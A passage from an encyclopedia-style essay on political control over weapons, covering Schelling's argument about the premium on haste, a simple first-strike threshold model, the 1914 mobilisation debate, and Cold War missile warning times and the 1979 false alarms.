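# Political control over weapons and autonomous systems

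## How a weapon can take choices away from political leaders

Political control over weapons is the ability of the leaders responsible for a war to decide whether, when and how their forces use weapons, and to stop that use. In most states those leaders are a president or prime minister and a few ministers. They work through command and control, the people, procedures and communications through which orders reach weapons. The law determines who may give orders, but technology strongly affects whether an order can arrive in time, whether leaders have more than one order to choose from, and whether anyone can take an order back.

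In the late 1950s, nuclear bombers and the first long-range missiles made it urgent for American strategists to understand how weapons affect political leaders' choices. They came to believe that some military technologies leave leaders less time, fewer options or no way to reverse a decision, while others give them more time and options. The central figure was Thomas Schelling, an economist who had turned to nuclear strategy. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he argued that weapons which reward the side that moves first make war more likely, even between governments that would both rather stay at peace. He cited the railway mobilisations of 1914 as a warning. Later writers have applied the same reasoning to cyber weapons, hypersonic missiles and artificial intelligence.

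### Political control and operator control

Operator control is the ability of the people running a weapon, such as a pilot, a radar crew or a technician at a console, to understand, direct and stop it. A weapon can give its operators good control and political leaders poor control, or the reverse. People often use the term "human control" for both kinds without distinguishing them.

A missile crew that knows its equipment thoroughly and can halt a launch at any point before ignition might receive a valid order from a president who has had only a few minutes to consider a radar report. Operator control is intact in this case, but political control is weak because the president had almost no chance to find out what the decision involved. A coded lock on a nuclear weapon reduces operator control and strengthens political control, because the crew can no longer arm the weapon without a code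 from above.

It follows that putting a person at a console does not by itself give any choice back to a government.

### Five ways a technology changes a leader's choices

The most familiar way a weapon takes choices away from political leaders is by leaving them less time to decide. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) wrote that weapon developments since the war had "inhumanly compressed the time available to make the most terrible decisions". Faster flight is only one cause. In *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, Christopher Chyba (2020) points out that a weapon also shortens the time for a decision when it puts command posts or retaliatory forces at risk sooner than older weapons could. The leader must then act before losing them, no matter how long the missiles aimed at cities will take to arrive.

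A technology also changes how many options leaders have. Equipment and plans built for one large move may not permit a small one, as the tsar's government found in July 1914, when it could not convert a partial mobilisation into a full one. When one side has few options, the other side can lose options too. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, observed that a threat of all-out retaliation also removes an enemy's lesser options, because an enemy who decides to defy the threat has every reason to begin with an all-out attack.

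Leaders' choices also depend on reversibility, meaning whether they can undo a step and what they lose by doing so. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight. More often leaders can undo a step but are left weaker by it, because forces that stand down after an alert are for a while less ready than if they had never gone on alert.

The quality of information matters just as much, and new technology can improve or degrade it. Sensors give leaders more information but also raise false alarms. An attacker may jam an early-warning satellite or feed it false data. Better encryption makes such forgeries easier to catch, which Chyba gives as one possible reason for China's launch of an experimental quantum-communication satellite in 2016. Some events stay ambiguous even when the sensors work. A government that finds intruders in its command network may be unable to tell ordinary espionage from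 the start of a nuclear first strike, because the evidence can be the same in both cases.

The last issue is who holds authority to act. A government that fears losing its leaders or its communications in the first minutes of a war may give commanders permission in advance, which is called predelegation. With enough automation, there may be no point at which anyone decides. Chyba borrows from "normal accident" theory, which studies systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and too fast for people to step in effectively. Such systems are prone to serious failures, and the usual safety practices sometimes make them worse.

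Formal authority also gives leaders little control if they do not know how the system works. Schelling quoted the military historian Michael Howard on the "bland ignorance" of the leaders of 1914 about the mobilisation machinery they relied on. Schelling added that decisions about alerts are made at a level of government so high that the experts take no part in them, and that everyone who manages a country on the brink of war is doing it for the first time.

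The five do not add up to a score, because a technology can easily improve a leader's position in one respect while ruining it in another. Better warning gives leaders more information, but it may also tempt them to rely on weapons they must launch within minutes of an alarm. Having more options gives leaders more to choose from, but they need longer to weigh them.

### Schelling's argument about haste

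In "Meteors, Mischief, and War", a magazine essay that began as a review of novels about nuclear catastrophe, Schelling (1960) wrote, "Accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." A meteor on a radar screen, a deranged general or a stray rocket may trigger a decision, but someone still has to make it. An account of accidental war therefore has to explain why a sane leader might choose war on thin evidence.

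His explanation is the premium on haste, the advantage that a weapon or plan gives to the side that acts first. If it makes no difference whether a country strikes an hour before its enemy or an hour after, its leaders can wait for better evidence. But if that hour decides which side still has an air force, they are under great pressure to treat a doubtful alarm as real. The enemy's leaders are under the same pressure, and each side knows this. So even if neither side wants a war, a leader may strike to forestall an attack that the enemy would launch only to forestall his.

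In calm times, a government considering an attack compares war with peace. In a bad crisis, it compares starting a war now with facing a worse one that the other side may start within the hour. Schelling insisted that deterrence must make starting a war look unattractive even as insurance against that worse war. Fear of retaliation helps deter an attack, but fear of the other side's first strike encourages one by making an early attack look cautious.

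The number of weapons each side has tells us little about whether those weapons take choices away from political leaders. Schelling imagined a case in which one aircraft can destroy 45 on an airfield. Catching the enemy's planes on the ground may then decide the war, while having more planes is only a modest advantage. He treated strength and stability as separate dimensions of military power, and by stability he meant how safe it is to wait rather than attack first.

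Schelling also described a subtler problem than speed, a system that can "coerce a decision". This happens when a country can stay ready for only a short time, so that leaders who wanted only to be prepared must soon choose between fighting and ending up less ready than before. Bombers that have taken off on a warning and missiles whose fuel will not keep are examples, but Schelling's most telling example is fallout shelters, which are not weapons and which nobody designed to force a decision. Shelters protect people only if they are inside, and the orderly time to fill them is before a war begins. But a government that sends its cities underground gives the enemy a strong hint that it expects war and perhaps means to start one. After two or three weeks, supplies and patience run short. The leaders must then either bring everybody up, which announces that the country's readiness has run out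 or that the danger is passing, or have the war while the population is still sheltered.

The Israeli army of the 1960s posed the same problem in conventional war. It consisted largely of reservists, and calling them up took most of the able-bodied labour force away from work, so the country could not stay mobilised for long. Once it had mobilised, its leaders had to choose between striking before enemy forces had assembled and negotiating in the hope that both sides would send their men home. Leaders who foresee this trap may not dare to mobilise at all, which is also a coerced decision.

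Standing down from an alert is also dangerous. Two sides on extraordinary alert may deter each other, but whichever relaxes first exposes itself to attack. Schelling wanted governments to work out in advance how they would stand down together, with observers if necessary.

A country can reduce the premium on haste in two ways. It can spend money on warning, so that its forces get away before an attack lands, or on a survivable force, which can retaliate after an attack and so need not act on a warning. The two are partly substitutes and compete for the same money, but they leave a leader with very different choices. A leader with fifteen minutes of warning and vulnerable weapons must either act and risk starting a war by mistake, or wait and risk losing the force if the alarm is genuine. A survivable force gives the leader a few minutes, or a few hours, to find out whether it is. It also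 brings what Schelling called "double security", because an enemy who knows that the other side can safely wait has less to fear from it and can wait as well. Both sides can follow the rule "When in doubt, wait" if both have survivable forces.

Having fewer weapons does not always reduce the danger of accidental war, which complicates the case for disarmament. A small or exposed force makes its owner nervous, which gives the enemy reason to be nervous too. Good communications, hardening and dispersal all cost money, so a safer arsenal may well be more expensive.

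Schelling's goal is called crisis stability, a condition in which neither side gains by striking first, even when war looks likely. Chyba's wider definition also requires the relationship to be robust against nuclear use caused by false information or a breakdown of command and control. This addition matters for political control because two countries might both have perfectly survivable forces, and so no reason to hurry, and still suffer a launch that neither government ordered.

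### A small model of the decision to strike

The reasoning about haste fits into a few lines of arithmetic. The model below is an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

A leader in a crisis can wait or strike first. If both sides wait, there is no war and the payoff is 0. If the leader waits and the other side attacks, the payoff is L. If the leader strikes first, there is war and the payoff is F. Both L and F are negative, but L is worse because a first strike destroys some of the weapons the other side would otherwise use. Let p be the leader's estimate of the chance that the other side will attack.

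Waiting is then worth p × L on average, and striking is worth F whatever p may be. A leader who simply compares the two strikes when F is greater than p × L. Dividing by L, a negative number, turns the inequality round:

p > F/L

The ratio F/L is the probability of an enemy attack above which a leader does better to strike first. Suppose a surprise attack can wipe out most of either side's forces, so that F = −30 and L = −100. The threshold is then 30 per cent, and a leader who sees only a one-in-three chance of an enemy attack should, on these figures, start the war.

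If both sides have survivable forces, with F = −90 and L = −95, the threshold rises to about 95 per cent, and only a leader who is nearly certain of attack has a reason to go first. Most of the change comes from F, because striking first is much worse when enough of the other side's weapons survive to retaliate. A government that protects its own missiles therefore mainly raises its opponent's threshold. It benefits because the opponent is then less likely to attack.

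The gap between the thresholds matters when a warning system is imperfect. Suppose the leader puts the chance of attack at 1 per cent before any alarm, and the sensors detect 99 per cent of real attacks but also sound an alarm on 2 per cent of the occasions when there is no attack. After an alarm, the chance that an attack is under way is 0.0099 / (0.0099 + 0.0198), or one in three. That is above the threshold for vulnerable forces but far below the one for survivable forces.

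If there is time to check a second, independent sensor of the same quality and it shows nothing, the estimate drops to about 0.5 per cent. If the second sensor also raises an alarm, the estimate rises to roughly 96 per cent, just above even the higher threshold. But at that point striking is worth −90 and waiting about −91, so getting the answer immediately makes little difference.

### What the model leaves out

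The model treats p as a fixed number, but in Schelling's argument it changes, since each leader's fear depends on a guess about the other's. His 1958 paper "The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack" modelled this as a process in which two sides keep adjusting to each other's alarm. Wilson (2019), a historian of science, traces the technique in *Keynes Goes Nuclear* to Schelling's training in Keynesian macroeconomics, where he had used much the same mathematics to analyse the stability of national income. Wilson concludes that the logic of deterrence did not dictate the idea of stability. Schelling chose a model that he knew how to build, and other strategists, foremost among them Albert Wohlstetter of the RAND Corporation, attached it to proposals for basing and protecting bombers that they had worked out years earlier. The argument may still be right, but its popularity among people who already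 wanted protected forces is poor evidence for it.

The leader in the model also calculates calmly and knows the values of F and L. Schelling acknowledged the weakness of this assumption. He defended rational behaviour as a productive premise for building theory and left it to later judgement whether the results would be a good approximation or a "caricature". A frightened cabinet may overestimate the benefit of striking first, or may be unable to bring itself to strike even when the calculation favours it.

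The model does not account for authority, because it assumes that one person decides and the forces obey. It leaves out an officer who acts without orders, a commander who already has permission to act, and an automatic system that responds before anyone has estimated p. These are failures of political control, and raising F/L does not directly prevent them.

The model also leaves out how often crises happen, since it begins with leaders already in one. Schelling conceded that some instability may encourage caution. He compared it to a canoe, which tips more easily than a rowboat but can be safer if that makes quarrelsome passengers sit still. Survivable forces that cut the chance of war in each crisis to a tenth of what it was would still leave the world worse off if governments, feeling safe, blundered into more than ten times as many crises. No one has good figures for either effect, and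 this remains a real gap in the case for stability.

The model gives a leader only two moves, but a real leader can also disperse forces, call the other government, offer a concession or accept a loss.

### Kroenig's objection

Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, bases much of his argument in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?* (2021) on that last omission. He calls the "use it or lose it" account of nuclear war a false dilemma. States in a crisis have many options besides launching a nuclear attack and suffering one, but the theory assumes that they will choose the riskiest and most harmful. That assumption fits poorly with the rest of deterrence theory, which predicts that governments will be very reluctant to attack a nuclear-armed state on purpose.

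Kroenig's own explanation is that new weapons lead to war by changing the balance of power. States rarely change their aims because of a new technology; they use it to pursue the aims they already had. In his view, the United States and its allies want to keep the existing international order, so giving them an advantage tends to reinforce it, while Russia and China want to revise it. A weapon that made it easier for Russia to seize territory in eastern Europe, or for China to take Taiwan, might tempt either to try. The United States might then defend the victim, and a conventional war between nuclear powers could turn nuclear. On this account, a technology that doesn't affect nuclear forces can still be dangerous if it shifts a local balance of power, or if a government believes it has. In support, Kroenig cites a data set of international crises in which Moscow began 13 of the 17 Cold War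 crises between the Soviet Union and its nuclear-armed opponents.

He adds that the stability school wrongly associates parity with peace. The bargaining theory of war and the statistical record both link parity with conflict, he writes, because evenly matched states find it harder to agree on who would win.

This criticism is partly persuasive, because Schelling's argument explains why a crisis might end in war but does little to explain why crises arise, or why some pairs of nuclear states hardly ever have one. However, the criticism about parity does not apply to Schelling, who thought comparing numbers revealed little and asked only that each side's forces could survive. He also took politics into account, writing in his *Reciprocal Measures* essay that military technology had "exacerbated" whatever propensities to war the political conflict already contained.

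Kroenig finds it extremely difficult to imagine the United States or its allies using a new military advantage to attack Russia or China. He may be right, but p in the model is the other side's estimate, and a Russian or Chinese leader facing an American weapon that could disarm him has to make that estimate without Kroenig's confidence. Kroenig himself recommends keeping a secure second-strike force. The two accounts disagree over how leaders get into a crisis. But Kroenig sees the nuclear danger in regional war, and his account also implies that once such a war has begun, it matters a great deal how much time, information and choice leaders' weapons leave them.

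### The same device, deployed differently

Kroenig asks who owns a weapon, and Chyba also asks where its owners put it and what orders go with it. The invention of the aircraft carrier did not upset the naval order by itself. The British navy introduced the carrier in 1917 and long treated it as a scout for the battleships, while Japan and the United States saw that carriers could change the nature of sea power and built their fleets accordingly.

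Chyba's nuclear example is closer to Schelling's concerns. Both superpowers learned to put several warheads on one missile, each with its own target. Such a missile is a tempting target in a silo that the enemy can hit, because one or two attacking warheads may destroy many. Putting it on a submarine that the enemy cannot find removes that temptation, but Chyba adds that a large number of accurate warheads at sea may still make the other side fear an overwhelming first strike. He argues that choices of deployment and doctrine can worsen or soften a technology's effect on stability.

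The effect also depends on the opponent. Missile defences might stabilise relations with a country that has very few long-range missiles, as North Korea did when Chyba wrote, by persuading it that an attack would fail. China could see the same interceptors as a means of destroying the few missiles that had survived an American first strike, which would give its leaders a reason to act quickly.

Schelling had reached a similar view by 1960. He thought that whether to welcome a reconnaissance satellite depended on whether it would mainly warn a defender or mainly give an attacker targets, and that its main role could change within a year. He called the need for this kind of analysis "discouraging". Experts would disagree about the consequences of any particular ban, and the public would struggle to follow the debate. By the time two governments had agreed on which radars or missiles to allow,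 new evidence might have overturned the reasons for the agreement.

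## Railway mobilisation in July 1914

Strategists have long repeated Schelling's warning about the railway mobilisations of 1914, but historians are much less sure that the railways were to blame. Two rulers tried to change their armies' plans in the last days before the war, and the dispute is largely about why they failed.

### How an army reached the frontier

In peacetime the armies of continental Europe consisted mainly of young conscripts and the professionals who trained them. Far more men had finished their service and gone home but could still be recalled. Mobilisation recalled these reservists. Telegrams and posters announced the first day, and each man travelled to a depot to collect a uniform and a rifle and join his unit. The units then went by train, with their horses, guns, fodder and ammunition, to assembly areas near the frontier, where they had to form up before the army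 was ready to march.

The people who ran the railway mobilisation had excellent operator control. Staff officers had planned the train schedules years ahead. Histories of the war usually put the German movement at about three million men in some 11,000 trains over roughly two weeks, or about one train leaving somewhere in Germany every two minutes, day and night. HistoryNet, a history magazine's site, describes millions of men across Europe reporting for duty and boarding their trains with remarkably little confusion.

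But mobilisation was hard to stop, because each train needed its stretch of track and its unloading platform at a set hour, and had to clear them for the next. A halt would have left regiments strung out along the lines, with gunners in one province and their guns in another. In passages from *Arms and Influence* reprinted in Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation* (2026), Schelling compared mobilisation to Grand Central station at rush hour, where any slowdown disrupts everything behind it.

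Stopping mobilisation was also dangerous, because the enemy's trains kept running. A country took the same steps to prepare for defence as for attack, so its neighbours could not tell from its trains which it intended.

European leaders feared even small delays in mobilising, as the statements collected in *The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) show. Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, told his cabinet that once German preparations began, each day's delay in calling up reservists would lose France ten to twelve miles of territory. Helmuth von Moltke, the German chief of the general staff, warned the chancellor in a letter of 29 July that Germany's military position was getting worse by the day as Russia and France prepared (*The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, 1914).

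Van Evera calculated from the record of the crisis that a country could gain at most about two to four days by going first, because governments usually detected an enemy's secret preparations within 6 to 18 hours and took a day or two to respond. At Joffre's rate, that lead amounted to between 20 and 48 miles. This was a significant advantage, about the size that the generals said would matter.

### Russia: one order, withdrawn and given again

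The crisis began on 28 June, when a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austrian throne in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia, sent it an ultimatum on 23 July and declared war on 28 July. Russia considered itself Serbia's protector and was allied with France. Germany supported Austria-Hungary.

The Russian government wanted to put pressure on Austria without threatening Germany, so on 28 July it announced that it would mobilise the next day against Austria alone. Van Evera writes that the generals only then told the ministers that no plan for a partial mobilisation existed. Anton Denikin, a Russian general who did not take part in those talks, wrote in his memoirs that a partial mobilisation would have been a "pure improvisation". Sending men and wagons towards Austria would upset the timetable for the German frontier, and the war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, warned the Tsar that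 putting it right would take a long time. The chief of staff, Nikolai Yanushkevich, told the foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, that a general mobilisation could not be carried out once a partial one had begun.

Nicholas II could therefore mobilise on both frontiers and alarm Germany, or mobilise on one and leave the other exposed. On 29 July he approved general mobilisation, but that evening he withdrew the order after receiving a telegram from his cousin the Kaiser, and let only the partial mobilisation go ahead. The order was easy to withdraw because the telegraph office had not yet sent it. On the afternoon of the 30th Sazonov persuaded him to approve general mobilisation again, and the order went out at about six o'clock.

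Sazonov does not seem to have understood what mobilising the whole army involved, since he hoped to do it without a public announcement. According to the historian Luigi Albertini, whom Van Evera cites, red posters calling up reservists were all over St Petersburg the next morning, and the German ambassador caused "real stupefaction" by walking into the foreign ministry with one. Berlin had reliable confirmation of the mobilisation at 11.45 that morning and ordered its own preliminary measures at one o'clock.

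Partial mobilisation may not have been as impossible as the generals claimed. Van Evera thinks they probably never planned for it because they considered it dangerous, and then exaggerated the difficulties for the same reason. He acknowledges that he has little direct evidence of their motives. But Yanushkevich explained afterwards that the staff had expected war with Germany as well as Austria, and that leaving the German front open might have brought "a terrible disaster". Ministers could have challenged that strategic argument much more easily than a technical claim about railway timetables.

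The Russian staff was also able to prepare alternative schedules. 1914-1918-online's *Pre-war Military Planning (Russian Empire)* describes an 1890 mobilisation schedule that already contained two options, one of them for a war in which Germany sent its main force against Russia. In 1914 ministers hoped to keep the war small, but they had no schedule for a limited war.

### Germany: the Kaiser's question

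The German war plan was named after Alfred von Schlieffen, a former chief of the general staff. It was based on the assumptions that France would join any war between Germany and Russia, and that Russia would take longer to assemble its army. Most of the German army would therefore go west, cross Belgium and defeat France before turning on Russia.

On 1 August, the day Germany ordered mobilisation, its ambassador in London, Prince Lichnowsky, reported that Britain might stay neutral if Germany did not attack France. The Kaiser saw a chance to fight Russia alone and told Moltke to march the whole army east. Moltke said it could not be done. The blog Chicago Boyz (2018) gives the well-known version of his reply, that "the deployment of millions cannot be improvised", that the arrangements had taken a year of work, and that if the Kaiser insisted, he would get "a disorganized mob of armed men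 with no arrangements for supply".

The Kaiser told Moltke, "Your uncle would have given me a different answer." Moltke's uncle, also called Helmuth, had been chief of staff until 1888. The remark was spiteful but had some basis, because the elder Moltke's later war plan was for a limited attack on Russia and a defence against France.

The Kaiser did not give in straight away. According to Historydraft's *Wrong Information*, he insisted that the army stay out of Luxembourg until he had heard from another cousin, George V. In a telegram to George, quoted by Weapons and Warfare, he wrote that for "technical reasons" he could no longer countermand the mobilisation, but that if Britain guaranteed French neutrality he would not attack France and would use his troops elsewhere. Britain had made no such offer. According to the encyclopaedia article *Helmuth von Moltke the Younger*, the ambassador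 had misread the British foreign secretary. When George's reply corrected the mistake, the Kaiser told Moltke that he could do what he wanted.

So nobody tested Moltke's answer. General Hermann von Staab, the head of the general staff's railway department, heard about the conversation only after the war and took it as an insult to his department. In 1925 he published a book in reply, setting out how he could have moved a million men in four armies to the east in ten days (Tsouras 2013).

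Staab was defending his own department eleven years after the event, and he did not have to run any trains. Even if his tables were right, they addressed only whether the railways could deliver a million men to the Russian frontier. Moltke also had to consider whether the men would have supplies and a plan of campaign when they arrived, and whether France would attack Germany from behind. Still, Van Evera also believes that German soldiers exaggerated the difficulty of turning east, and says that many other observers share this view.

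The Kaiser had no way to settle the point on the evening of 1 August. The only expert with him thought the order would be disastrous for other reasons.

### War by timetable?

The British historian A. J. P. Taylor called the outcome a "war by timetable" in the title of a 1969 book. The phrase now stands for the idea that military schedules took control away from statesmen who might otherwise have settled the crisis. Barbara Tuchman had expressed the same idea in *The Guns of August* (1962), where the heads of state try to back away from the brink but "the pull of military schedules" drags them forward.

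In Schelling's account, railways and reserves together gave each government good reason to hurry, even if no one lost control. He thought geography mattered as much as the machinery. If the great powers had been islands separated by a hundred miles of rough water, the same technology would have favoured the defender, who could have sunk the troopships on the way and met the survivors on the beaches. In that world, he wrote, even an aggressor would have had to goad his opponent into starting the war.

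Van Evera accepts that the leaders of 1914 felt hurried but denies that the technology gave them good reason to. Rapid-firing rifles, machine guns, barbed wire and railways had strengthened the defence. Europe's soldiers had persuaded themselves that these technologies favoured the attacker, a belief he calls a "cult of the offensive".

The French general Ferdinand Foch calculated that better guns must help the attacker, but he ignored the fact that attackers cross open ground while defenders can lie in a trench. In his example, 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, which gives the attackers an advantage of 1,000 bullets a minute. If everyone has a weapon that fires ten times as fast, the advantage grows to 10,000, but the ratio is still two to one.

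On this account, the rigid plans followed from the false belief. If a small lead could decide the war, it was reckless for Russia to leave the German frontier unguarded or for Germany to wait while its enemies assembled. Generals who understood the strength of the defence would have feared a few days' delay much less, and would have leaned towards flexible plans for one frontier at a time. The National Interest's *The Great War* adds that the belief was so attractive because an army could keep a war short only by winning it quickly, and could win quickly only by attacking.

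Schelling's account implies that governments need different weapons, or at least a different way of deploying them, whereas Van Evera's implies that the armies of 1914 would have been much safer with the same railways if they had better judged how the fighting would go once the troops arrived. The course of the war mostly supports Van Evera, since the German attack in the west failed and the defence held there for most of four years. He concludes that the war was pre-emptive only "in some modest measure", and gives a large place to the German belief that within two or three years Russia would be too strong to fight, which flexible timetables would not have changed.

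In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), an exchange centred on his article, Marc Trachtenberg draws on research showing that Moltke had no great faith in a quick victory. As early as 1905 Moltke expected a war with France alone to be a "long and tedious struggle", and in some studies his own staff judged it impossible to encircle the French army. This weakens the idea of a widespread delusion, but perhaps not the argument about haste, since a general who doubts that an early attack will succeed may still be convinced that a late one will go worse.

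### What the leaders knew

Trachtenberg mainly disputes the view that the politicians were taken by surprise. On 24 and 25 July the Russian government decided to support Serbia even if it meant war, and began secret preparations that would let it mobilise faster later. He argues that the secrecy shows that Russia's leaders knew the risk, because they could have taken harmless steps openly. They also knew that German plans depended on Germany's lead in mobilising, so Germany would have to respond if Russia reduced that lead. He remarks that blaming the schedules has always been appealing because it absolves the politicians.

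Trachtenberg accepts part of the older argument, calling the claim that Russia's general mobilisation prevented a negotiated settlement "largely correct". Up to 29 July the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had treated Russian threats as a bluff. That day he learned of Russia's partial mobilisation, and at three o'clock the next morning he demanded that Austria accept a negotiated settlement, writing that Germany must not let Vienna drag it into "a world conflagration". Britain was at last offering to help find terms, but Russia's general mobilisation cut these efforts short. Trachtenberg adds, however, that the negotiations had begun only because mobilisation had made war look likely. Jervis and colleagues treat this as a bargaining problem: a threat persuades people to talk only if it carries a real danger of war, and war may break out before the talks succeed.

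Van Evera thinks Germany apparently decided to attack when it heard of Russia's *partial* mobilisation, before it knew of the general one, so he considers the role of Russia's inflexible plans "overblown". He explains the late German peace efforts by Germany's discovery that Britain would not stay neutral. If he is right, even a perfect plan for partial mobilisation might not have prevented war. Bethmann's telegram to Vienna is hard to reconcile with a firm decision for war on the 29th, but it may well show a divided government, with the chancellor looking for a way out while the generals pressed for war.

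Dale Copeland, replying to Trachtenberg, regards the order of the mobilisations as a distraction. He argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a settlement because it wanted to fight before Russia grew stronger, while Russia and France mobilised because they could see the war coming. Jarausch takes a milder view in *The Illusion of Limited War* (1969), which is based on the diary of Bethmann's assistant. He argues that Bethmann backed a local war in the Balkans as a "calculated risk", knowing that it might bring in Russia and France. Historians still disagree about which reading is right, but on either one, Germany's leaders had accepted the chance of a great war before any timetable constrained them.

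### How much the machinery decided

The French case shows that an army could mobilise and then wait. France also had the railways and the reserve army, and its generals were as committed to attacking as any others. Yet its government held its troops ten kilometres back from the German border, as Tsouras notes, to show that it intended no attack.

Germany could not mobilise and then wait, because its plan depended on capturing Liège, a fortified Belgian town that controlled a railway junction on the route to France. The Germans had to take the town with its tunnels and bridges intact, before the Belgians could prepare, so special units were to attack as soon as mobilisation began. Van Evera points out that Germany's only plan was therefore to mobilise and attack at once, so any mobilisation elsewhere that forced Germany to follow would end in war.

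The planners kept the Liège operation secret from Bethmann, the head of the government, and possibly from the Kaiser. Bethmann understood that fighting would quickly follow mobilisation, but he did not know that the army was committed to attacking a neutral country's fortress within days.

The plans also limited what other governments could ask for. Van Evera thinks Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, would probably have given up Russia's interests in the Balkans to keep the peace. But all of Russia's preparations were for attack, so Grey could not ask it to limit itself to defensive measures. He could either ask it to stay unprepared, which he thought unreasonable, or say nothing.

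The railways themselves made mobilisation fast and damaging to interrupt. But governments had lost most of their options years earlier, when staff officers wrote plans for the wars they expected and politicians did not ask what else the army could do. Taylor's phrase "war by timetable" fits the last two or three days of July fairly well, but it fits the preceding month poorly, because the governments in Vienna, Berlin and St Petersburg were then taking risks they could have declined.

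A workable plan for partial mobilisation would have let the Tsar threaten Austria without disrupting his timetable for mobilising in the north. Its value would have depended on Germany's response, and on 29 July the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, told the Russians that Germany would have to mobilise even if Russia mobilised only against Austria.

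## Bombers, missiles and the minutes available for a decision

The armies of 1914 needed days or weeks to assemble after the order to mobilise, but an intercontinental missile reaches its target in about half an hour. How much choice a president has in that time depends on the weapons the country owns, and above all on what happens to them if nobody gives an order.

### What each weapon allows

The bomber is the only one of the main long-range nuclear weapons that can turn back. Under the American procedure called positive control, crews flew towards their targets and went home unless they received a further order to attack, so a crew whose radio failed would not attack. That rule would have helped an enemy who could jam the radios or kill the president, but it also gave a government that had acted on a false alarm some hours to discover its mistake.

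In the passages that Isegoria reprints, Schelling pointed out that bombers leaving on a warning should fly straight towards the enemy, because if the war is real they cannot spare the fuel to circle. Bombers that are recalled are vulnerable for a while after they return, because their crews are tired, they are low on fuel, some need repairs, and they are no longer synchronized. Planners can arrange for an orderly return by making the attack somewhat less efficient, but Schelling thought they might leave this out of their plans, as the railway staffs had.

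The other side may also see the bombers coming. In *Crisis Stability in Soviet-American Strategic Relations*, the political scientist Charles Hermann lists sending bombers to their holding points among the steps that one government sees as prudent defence and the other as preparation for attack. Some American strategists liked this visibility because a president could show resolve by ordering the bombers into the air. Schelling replied that a display involving no sacrifice or risk probably impresses nobody, so a display would have to be dangerous to be useful.

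Early missiles had a similar problem on the ground. The Atlas, the first American intercontinental missile, used refrigerated liquid oxygen. Crews loaded it shortly before launch, and it then boiled away. After ordering the fuelling, a leader had to launch the missile soon or it would no longer be ready.

Solid fuel removed that problem. The Minuteman, which replaced the Atlas in the 1960s, can sit in an underground silo for years and launch within minutes of an order. But a silo cannot move, the Soviet Union could find out where each one was, and nobody can call the missile back after launch. As Soviet missiles became more accurate, the deadline for a decision came to depend on when enemy warheads would arrive instead of on the fuel.

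A hidden submarine has no such deadline, so its crew and the president can wait for weeks. Schelling observed that the high price of Polaris, the first American submarine missile, paid for the ability to survive an attack and did little to make it a better weapon for starting one. However, a submarine can also fire from close to an enemy's coast, which may leave the enemy's government only a few minutes to decide how to respond.

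### Half an hour, with deductions

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater to the Armed Services Committee, puts the flight of a Soviet intercontinental missile at about 30 minutes. Infrared satellites would detect the burning rocket motors shortly after launch, and ground radars would detect the missiles some minutes later. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning and the radars of the early 1960s gave about 15, so waiting for radar to confirm a satellite warning could use up nearly half the flight.

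Officers then have to assess the data and reach the president. After the decision, the order has to reach the crews, who must check that it is genuine and launch the missiles from their silos before the incoming warheads land. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, understood that the president would have three to seven minutes to decide. The radars of the 1960s gave three to seven minutes of warning in total against missiles fired from submarines near the coast.

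A president has to decide within minutes only if the country plans to launch on warning, meaning that it would fire its missiles based on sensor reports of an attack, before any warhead has landed. American planners usually call this option "launch under attack". A government that plans to absorb the attack and reply later can take longer to decide, provided that its weapons and its means of commanding them survive.

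At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon rang Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, to tell him that a West Coast radar had detected a submarine-launched missile, with "high confidence", and that it would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. No second radar confirmed it, and the object turned out to be an old rocket body falling out of orbit. In his memorandum *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (the SIOP was the American nuclear war plan), Odom (1979) told Brzezinski how chilling it was to wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". He was comforted that the White House switchboard could have connected Carter instantly, but added that the president would have had only uncertain data, too poor for any confident decision.

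### November 1979: a test on the live screens

American officers dealt with doubtful signals in three stages. A missile display conference linked the duty officers at four command posts. If the signal still looked threatening, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The president joined only at the third stage, the missile attack conference. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 display conferences about possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980, or nearly two a week, in addition to 3,703 routine ones. Four signals led to a threat assessment conference, and none led to a missile attack conference.

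One of the four came on 9 November 1979. Screens at the headquarters of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, showed a mass Soviet attack. Software that simulated an attack to test NORAD's computers had somehow fed the live displays, and the same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off. The airborne command post from which the president was supposed to direct a nuclear war also took off, without the president or the defense secretary on board.

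Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to Carter in a memorandum in *NORAD False Alarm* by Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979). Within sixty seconds, he wrote, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon, who had direct links to the sensors, had noticed signs that the attack could not be real. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and tracked none. In less than six minutes the conference had judged the warning false, and no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert.

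This account did not satisfy the White House. Carter wrote on the memorandum, "This was a serious mistake and should have been reported to me immediately," according to the notes in *National Security Policy*, a State Department volume of documents from his presidency. Brzezinski's deputy, David Aaron, called the memorandum "an unbelievable fuzzy-ball" and complained that nobody could tell from it what had happened. The National Security Archive later reported that, eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles, NORAD had concluded that an attack was under way. That is hard to reconcile with Brown's figure of six minutes, and Brown was defending a system he was responsible for.

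NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but could not get the money. Brown assured Carter that new rules on connecting test equipment had made a repetition impossible, but the next failure had a different cause.

### June 1980: stray 2s

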